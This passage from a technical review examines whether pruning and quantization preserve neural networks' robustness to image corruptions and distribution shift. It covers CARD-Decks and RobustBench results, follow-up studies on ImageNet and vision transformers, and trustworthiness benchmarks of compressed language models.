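| Dense | 53.2% | 72.9% | 85.6% | 79.4% |
| LRR | 54.0% | 76.5% | 87.2% | 81.9% |
| Biprop, share varies by layer | 56.3% | 72.1% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Biprop, same share in every layer | 64.9% | 70.0% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

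LRR hardly helped against noise, the family of corruptions where Hooker and colleagues had found the worst damage. Biprop with the same share pruned in every layer gained almost 12 points on noise and lost two to four points on everything else. Its average of 73.4% is about the same as the dense network's, but the two networks have quite different strengths.

Three of the LLNL researchers worked on a follow-up study, *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022), which similarly found that edge-popup and biprop made networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions such as noise. For these corruptions, networks that were less accurate on clean images were sometimes more accurate on corrupted ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

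### Repeated pruning or longer training?

To find out why rewinding worked better than fine-tuning, Diffenderfer and colleagues turned one into the other step by step. They used ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity without augmentation.

| Procedure | Total epochs | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Prune once, fine-tune for 40 epochs | 200 | 68.0% |
| Prune once, fine-tune for 148 epochs | 308 | 70.9% |
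| Prune once, retrain for 148 epochs with the learning rate rewound | 308 | 72.6% |
| Prune in 4 rounds with rewinding | 752 | at least 75% |
| Prune in 13 rounds with rewinding (standard LRR) | 2,084 | at least 75% |

Rewinding the learning rate added 1.7 points with no extra training. The result was still below the dense network's 73.7%, and only repeated rounds raised it further. Four rounds gave most of the benefit, so the standard thirteen may be unnecessary.

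The rounds also add training, though. If the dense network trains for $T$ epochs and each of $n$ rounds rewinds the schedule to epoch $r$, the total is

$$(n+1)T - nr = 14 \times 160 - 13 \times 12 = 2084$$

epochs. That is 13 times the 160 epochs that the dense ResNet-18 received. Diffenderfer and colleagues report no dense network with the same budget, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of removing weights from the effect of training for longer while the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls.

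Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, ran the missing comparison on clean images. They trained a dense VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with the full LRR procedure but removed no weights. Its test accuracy was indistinguishable from that of any pruned version that kept more than 1% of its weights. *Cyclic Sparse Training* (2024) likewise found that a dense network generalised better when trained for as many cycles as LRR uses than when trained in the standard way.

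When Jin and colleagues gave some training images wrong labels, pruning did have an effect of its own, making the networks fit those labels less closely. With 15% of the labels wrong, pruning VGG-16 to the best sparsity improved its generalization by 5.2%.

LRR's small advantage on clean images therefore likely comes from the training schedule, and its 1.9-point advantage on corrupted images may well too. This would not weaken the CARD hypothesis, which requires only comparable robustness, since LRR still removed 95% of the weights without losing robustness. But it would weaken the stronger claim in the paper's subtitle, that compression can improve robustness.

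### CARD-Decks

Since a CARD is small, several fit in less memory than one dense network. Diffenderfer and colleagues combined two, four or six into an ensemble they call a CARD-Deck. Some members train with AugMix, and the others train on images with Gaussian noise (a random change to every pixel) added half the time.

The two kinds of training have complementary strengths. A dense ResNet-18 trained with Gaussian noise reached 91.3% on noisy test images and only 70.6% on images with altered contrast. With AugMix, it scored 81.7% and 91.0%. The simple version of the deck averages the predictions of all its members, while the "domain-adaptive" version has a gate that selects members to suit the images:

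1. Take 5,000 training images with each kind of augmentation, and compute each image's power spectrum, the amount of variation at each spatial frequency.
2. Replace every value in the spectrum by its reciprocal, then scale the spectrum to length one. Call the scaled result $\hat F$.
3. Do the same for a batch of 100 test images and average the results.
4. For each augmentation, find the distance from the batch average to the nearest augmented training image:

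$$d(X,Y) = \min_{1\le i\le P}\left\|\hat F(X_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat F(Y_j)\right\|$$

5. Choose the augmentation with the smallest distance, and average the predictions of the members that trained with it.

In the formula, $X$ holds the $P = 5000$ training images and $Y$ the $M = 100$ test images. Taking the reciprocal gives more weight to high frequencies, where photographs have little power and noise shows up most clearly. Suppose an image has power 100, 10 and 1 in three frequency bands, and noise adds 4 to each. When scaled to length one, the clean and noisy spectra are 0.05 apart without the reciprocal and 0.25 apart with it.

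The gate usually sent images to the more accurate members. Nearly all images with Gaussian, shot or impulse noise went to the members trained with noise, and nearly all those with fog, motion blur or altered contrast went to the AugMix members. It made mistakes on frost, where it sent 61% of the images to the noise-trained members, and on JPEG compression, where it sent every image to the AugMix members. In both cases the other members were more accurate.

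The best deck contained six double-width ResNet-18s, each pruned to 95% sparsity with LRR. It reached 96.8% on clean images and 92.75% on corrupted ones with 53.58 megabytes of weights. RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust classifiers, lists it at 96.56% and 92.78%. The previous record holder, a ResNet-50, scored 94.93% and 92.17% with 94.12 megabytes. A deck of six biprop networks scored 95.2% and 90.5%. Its weights take up 1.7 megabytes if only their signs are counted, or about 15 megabytes if their positions are included. The dense double-width ResNet-18 trained with AugMix scored 95.6% and 89.3% with 179 megabytes.

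Those are strong results for the memory used, but the gate contributed little to the record:

| Members | LRR, all averaged | LRR, gated | Biprop, all averaged | Biprop, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.8% | 91.8% | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| 6 | 92.7% | 92.75% | 90.0% | 90.5% |

The gate added one point with two LRR members and 0.05 points with six. The one-point gain is over a weak baseline, because the averaged pair scored 90.8%, the same as its AugMix member alone. A single biprop network trained with AugMix scored 88.6%, more than the biprop pair scored with or without the gate.

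The gate also relies on all 100 images in a batch having the same corruption, as they do in CIFAR-10-C. If a camera took one picture in fog and the next with sensor noise, the batch's average spectrum would match neither corruption.

A more serious problem is that Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich had discouraged training on the test corruptions, and RobustBench attaches a warning about this to another network trained with Gaussian noise, but not to the CARD-Decks. In the ResNet-18 version at 95% sparsity, one AugMix member scored 79.2% under Gaussian noise, and an averaged deck of six scored 89.3%. That corruption accounts for about two fifths of the deck's total gain, and the three kinds of noise together account for about three quarters. On fog and altered contrast, the deck did slightly worse than the single network. The record beat its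 predecessor by only 0.58 points, so it probably depended on the noise training.

Diffenderfer and colleagues compared their decks with single dense networks, not with ensembles of dense networks, which would also have gained from averaging. Training six LRR members takes about as many epochs as 78 ordinary dense runs. The deck saves memory when in use if the hardware can store and run sparse networks efficiently.

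### What the theory supports

Diffenderfer and colleagues offer two theoretical arguments. One applies the existence theorems for strong tickets to a robust target network $F$. The subnetwork $f$ approximates $F$ on both clean and corrupted images, so it shares $F$'s robustness except on images where $F$ was close to changing its prediction. If each such subnetwork exists with probability $1-\delta$, the same result holds for a weighted average of $n$ of them with probability $(1-\delta)^n$. For a deck of six and $\delta = 0.01$, this probability is 94%.

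The argument shows that a subnetwork $f$ can be about as robust as the target $F$, but not that it can be more robust. It also compares the wrong networks for the CARD hypothesis, which is about a compressed network and the dense network it came from. The theorem finds $f$ inside a random network much larger than $F$. Even $f$ can be larger than $F$, because the proof for binary weights uses several units to approximate a single weight of the target.

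The other argument concerns the gate. It starts from a lower bound on the deck's accuracy under corruption:

$$\text{Rob}(D_C, f_{\text{Deck}}) \ge \sum_{a,c} w^a_c\,\big(R_a - G_a - S_{a,c}\big)$$

The weight $w^a_c$ is the probability that the gate sends images with corruption $c$ to the members trained with augmentation $a$. $R_a$ is those members' accuracy on their augmented training images, and $G_a$ is the difference between $R_a$ and their accuracy on new images with the same augmentation. $S_{a,c}$ is the further change in accuracy when the new images have corruption $c$ instead of augmentation $a$.

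Diffenderfer and colleagues then bound $S_{a,c}$ by a version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the images of each class would have to move to turn one set into the other. Choosing the closest augmentation minimizes this bound, but a smaller upper bound on a loss does not guarantee a smaller loss. If the bounds for two members are 10 and 20 points, their actual losses could be 9 and 5. The argument would apply equally to an ensemble of dense networks, so it gives no reason to expect compression to help.

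Neither argument explains why some pruning methods protect robustness and others damage it. A year later, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear which kinds of change in the data allow methods such as pruning to make a network more robust than its clean accuracy would predict, and which properties of the network are responsible. They tested several properties, including clean accuracy, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and response to different spatial frequencies, but none consistently explained robustness.

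## Later tests of the claim, from image classifiers to language models

*A Winning Hand* tested only convolutional networks, and most of its evidence came from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Other groups have since pruned networks trained on larger photographs, as well as vision transformers and language models.

### Two early tests on image classifiers

Hoffmann, Agnihotri and colleagues at the University of Freiburg ran a similar comparison at about the same time as the LLNL researchers and presented it at a 2021 workshop in *Towards improving robustness of compressed CNNs*. They used a hundred classes of ImageNet and tested on the ImageNet-C corruptions and on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, toys and other renditions. They augmented their training images with AugMix and with DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through randomly altered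 networks.

They removed the smallest half of a ResNet-50's weights and compared the result with a dense ResNet-18 of the same size. They also tried distillation, in which the small network learns to imitate the large one's outputs. These are the error rates:

| Network | Weights | Clean images | Corrupted images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, dense | 22.4 million | 6.2% | 20.6% | 40.9% |
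| ResNet-50, pruned | 11.1 million | 7.3% | 20.8% | 45.0% |
| ResNet-18, distilled | 11.2 million | 10.6% | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18, dense | 11.2 million | 13.0% | 28.0% | 53.6% |

Pruning barely increased error on corrupted images but added four points of error on renditions. The study therefore supports the claim that compression can preserve robustness to corruption, but suggests that this may not extend to other kinds of shift. It also supports starting with a large network and pruning it, although 50% sparsity is a mild test.

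Hoffmann and colleagues then pruned a ResNet-18 much more heavily. With augmentation, they could remove 90% of its weights without much loss of robustness, even when they just removed the smallest ones. A method called Hydra did even better. Like edge-popup, it learns a score for each weight, but it starts from a trained network and fine-tunes the remaining weights afterwards. The good result for pruning by size suggests that strong augmentation makes the choice of pruning method less important.

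Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?*, ran a broader comparison of tens of pruning methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They judged the subnetworks on distribution shifts, uncertainty estimates, interpretability and the shape of the loss surface. At an appropriate sparsity, a lottery ticket could match or beat the dense network on all four. But the appropriate sparsity ranged from 20% to 99.08%, and some distribution shifts were more sensitive to pruning than others. This supports the 2021 result in much the same form as the CARD hypothesis, which is that a good compressed network exists but researchers have to find the right setting for it.

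### Full ImageNet and vision transformers

Learning-rate rewinding (LRR), the pruning method that had done best at LLNL, gave a less favorable result in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025). The researchers applied it to two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and SwinV2, which cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. They trained all four on ImageNet and removed 20% of the remaining weights per round until almost none were left. They tested the networks on 17 sets of distorted images, including silhouettes, false colours, altered textures and synthetic noise.

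Accuracy on the distorted images generally fell as sparsity rose, with some exceptions that Cassano and colleagues call "sweet spots". ResNet-18 improved on silhouettes at sparsities of 20%, 83%, 89%, 93% and 96% (after 1, 8, 10, 12 and 14 rounds of pruning), on colour images at 49% and on false colours at 59%. These scattered peaks could easily be chance variation between training runs, so they only weakly support the idea that pruning improves robustness.

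The study also found that ResNet-18 degraded less than the larger ResNet-50 at high sparsity. This counts against the CARD hypothesis, which suggests that the larger network should tolerate pruning better. It doesn't clearly refute the hypothesis, because 95% sparsity may be too much for these networks on a task as hard as ImageNet. Still, it contradicts any reading of the 2021 result as showing that LRR makes networks more robust in general.

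Vision transformers can also be compressed by dropping image patches, or "tokens", during processing. *SPOT* (2025) used this method and reported accuracy on ImageNet-C comparable to the baseline, and in most cases better, with less computation. Token pruning leaves the weights in place, so the result is stronger evidence that image processing can be both efficient and robust than it is for the CARD hypothesis.

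### The CARD-Decks on the leaderboard

The best CARD-Deck is still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C leaderboard, with 92.78% accuracy on corrupted images. NoisyMix, a network from 2022, is second with the same score. It combines data augmentation with noise injected during training, and is slightly more accurate than the deck on clean images, at 96.73% compared with 96.56%.

NoisyMix achieved this with a single dense network, a WideResNet-28-4 with about 6 million weights. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 24 megabytes, less than half of the deck's 53.58 megabytes. The deck's six pruned members have about 13 million weights in total, not counting the memory needed to store their positions. The record therefore required neither pruning nor a large network, since a better training method produced the same accuracy in less space.

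The deck's long stay at the top is also less impressive than it sounds, because no entry on the list is newer than 2022. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, also includes tables of the models available for download. In those tables, a CARD-Deck leads on CIFAR-100-C, the equivalent test with a hundred classes, at 71.08%. The binary-weight deck is second at 69.09%, ahead of every network from other groups. On ImageNet-C, where the tables contain no CARDs, a dense vision transformer leads with 67.55%, compared with 39.48% for a standard ResNet-50.

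These tests are also becoming less informative about the largest vision models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that huge web image datasets already contain blur, compression artifacts and similar damage. Most of the ImageNet-C corruptions are therefore no longer out of distribution for a model trained on them.

### What the LLNL researchers studied next

*Models Out Of Line*, the 2022 follow-up, looked for properties that would predict which networks are robust. One of its new measures relies on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of striped patterns. Each pattern has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of the recognisable structure, such as edges, so the amplitudes can change a good deal without hiding the object.

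Fridovich-Keil and colleagues kept the phases of one image and gradually mixed in the amplitudes $a_1$ of another:

$$a(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,a_0 + \lambda\,a_1$$

They produced 100 images between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ and recorded when the network first changed its prediction. A robust network should keep its original prediction for longer. For CLIP, a family of models trained on images with captions, the amplitude measures often explained at least 90% of the variation in accuracy on shifted images. But for pruned networks, these measures did not explain most of the behavior on high-frequency corruptions such as noise.

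Two years later, four LLNL researchers turned to adversarial attacks and the benefits of scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, included Kailkhura and Konstantinos Parasyris. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the loss with a formula that, for perfect synthetic images, becomes

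$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images and $E$ is the loss that no amount of either can remove. The remaining letters are fitted constants.

The formula showed that earlier record holders had divided their computation badly between network size and training data. With a better division, a network three times smaller gained about one point of accuracy under attack for the same training computation, so a compact robust network can also be made without pruning. More computation raised the record from 71% to 74%.

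The formula also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Human accuracy appeared to level off at about the same point, because some attacks changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fit. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. These estimates apply to adversarial attacks and 2024 training methods, not to fog and blur.

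### Compressed language models

Kailkhura, Diffenderfer and Bartoldson were also part of a large collaboration that studied how compression affects language models, published as *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024). The team tested three models with 13 billion weights each: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, another chat model. They measured general knowledge and eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and out-of-distribution robustness.

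They compared pruning with quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, with binary weights as the extreme case. The two quantization methods they used, GPTQ and AWQ, work on an already trained model. GPTQ adjusts the weights to compensate for rounding errors, and AWQ protects the weights that matter most for typical inputs.

All the pruning followed a "2:4" pattern, which removes two of every four neighboring weights so that graphics processors can run the model faster. One method removed the smallest weights. Wanda multiplied each weight's size by the size of its input and removed the weights with the smallest products, so it would remove a weight of 0.5 with an input of 1 before a weight of 0.2 with an input of 5. SparseGPT also adjusted the remaining weights to limit the damage.

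The table gives the change in out-of-distribution robustness, in points out of 100, when each method halved the model's size. The last column shows the difference for a separately trained model with 7 billion weights.

| Model | 8-bit quantization | SparseGPT | Wanda | Smallest weights | Separate 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.0 to +0.7 | −7.9 | −14.3 | −7.5 | +8.4 |
| Llama 2 | −0.5 | −17.3 | −27.6 | −28.7 | −10.6 |
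| Vicuna | +0.2 | −5.2 | −10.3 | −5.3 | −2.6 |

Quantization left robustness nearly unchanged, but every pruned model became less robust. The pruned models also lost 13 to 26 points on general knowledge, so much of the drop in robustness probably came from a general loss of ability. However, seven of the nine pruned models became more resistant to adversarially altered text.

These results limit the 2021 claim more than they contradict it. Hong and colleagues pruned each model once and did not retrain it, whereas the methods that worked on image classifiers required many rounds of training. They note that repeated retraining is rarely practical for language models. The pruning that is practical for a large model is therefore close to the kind that performed poorly in *A Winning Hand*.

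Quantization had a limit too. With 4-bit weights, Llama 2 Chat lost no more than five points on any measure, and its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ. With 3-bit GPTQ, general knowledge fell by only about 8 points, but the toxicity score fell by about 50 and out-of-distribution robustness by about 30, so a test of general knowledge would have shown little of the damage. The 3-bit model responded to 80% of the prompts in the toxicity test, compared with 10% to 60% for the versions with more bits, and often ignored instructions. Some of its robustness errors were only errors of format, such as "neg" where the instructions required "negative".

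A newer study reached the same verdict on pruning with newer models, though these too date from 2024. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, pruned three models with SparseGPT and Wanda, again without retraining. Their robustness score combines adversarial tests with out-of-distribution ones. Each range covers the two methods:

| Model | Uncompressed | Pruned freely | Pruned 4 in every 8 | Pruned 2 in every 4 |
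|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 68.9% | 63.8–64.4% | 63.6–65.2% | 59.3–61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 60.6–61.0% | 54.9–57.3% | 47.3–56.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% | 58.6–61.0% | 56.4–60.3% | 53.4–56.5% |

All 18 pruned models were less robust than the originals. The stricter 2:4 pattern, which suits the hardware best, usually did the most harm. Lin and colleagues also report an overall average, which can hide large drops in individual scores. When Wanda pruned Llama 3.1 in the 2:4 pattern, the ethics score fell by 22 points and robustness by 24, but the average fell by only 4 because the fairness score doubled. A higher fairness score is not always an improvement. Hong and colleagues had traced one such gain to a model that refused to answer more than half the questions.

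With 4-bit weights, Qwen2.5 7B scored 67.7% to 68.1% on robustness, slightly above the original. Smaller models were less reliable. AWQ cost three of them between 5 and 9 points, while GPTQ never cost more than about 3. Even at 3 bits, GPTQ lowered the robustness of two small Qwen models by at most 2.4 points, so the collapse in Llama 2 Chat does not seem to be a general rule. (Lin and colleagues did not measure toxicity, where that collapse was worst.)

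One part of the CARD idea carries over to language models. Compressing a larger network was better than training a small one, although the compression that worked was quantization. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights takes about 0.75 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, while a model with 0.5 billion weights takes 1 gigabyte at the usual 16. The larger model, quantized with GPTQ, scored 67.3% on robustness, and the smaller one scored 62.4%.

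### Why might pruning improve robustness?

To explain the cases in which pruning did help, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe it as "a sort of regularization", meaning a restriction that stops a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. Jin and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels fit this account. There is also a little evidence from the Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly a network's output reacts to small changes in the input. Among networks pruned by rewinding, those with a lower norm tended to do better on mid-frequency corruptions such as pixelation, but the norm was rarely a good predictor elsewhere.

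Regularization cannot be the full explanation, though, because fine-tuning and gradual pruning remove just as many weights as LRR and still reduced robustness. LRR's much longer training explains that difference better, although the direct evidence for this explanation comes from clean images. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) provides related evidence from a vision transformer, DeiT-III. Zhang pruned it to 70% and 90% sparsity, retrained it, and compared it with a dense copy that had received the same extra training. On several measures of how the network responds to images, the extra training alone changed the results about as much as pruning did. Zhang did not test corrupted images, but a test of them would need the same control.

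However, extra training does not guarantee a gain. The networks that Cassano and colleagues pruned with LRR also went through many additional rounds of training, and their accuracy on distorted images mostly fell. Longer training also does not easily explain why biprop helped ResNet-18 only against noise. LRR and biprop may well need different explanations.

A third idea, that pruning removes spurious features, has the weakest support. Spurious features are clues that happen to accompany the right answer, such as water behind a seabird. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) mentions one report that dropping image patches can suppress such clues under corruption, but calls the evidence preliminary and specific to the dataset. Dropping patches also differs from pruning, which removes weights.

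Most of the evidence on removing weights points the other way. In one example from Cassano and colleagues, a dense ResNet-50 mistook a tench for a sturgeon, another fish. As they pruned the network, its answer changed to a chameleon and then to a Komodo dragon, and the parts of the image that influenced it most were increasingly the scales and the pattern of a net. They also cite earlier work in which a pruned network's attention shifted from objects to the background. Zhang looked for the smallest set of internal units that could reproduce a transformer's decision about one class. In the main comparison, these sets were slightly larger in the pruned networks than in the dense one, though one might expect them to be smaller if pruning removed superfluous clues.
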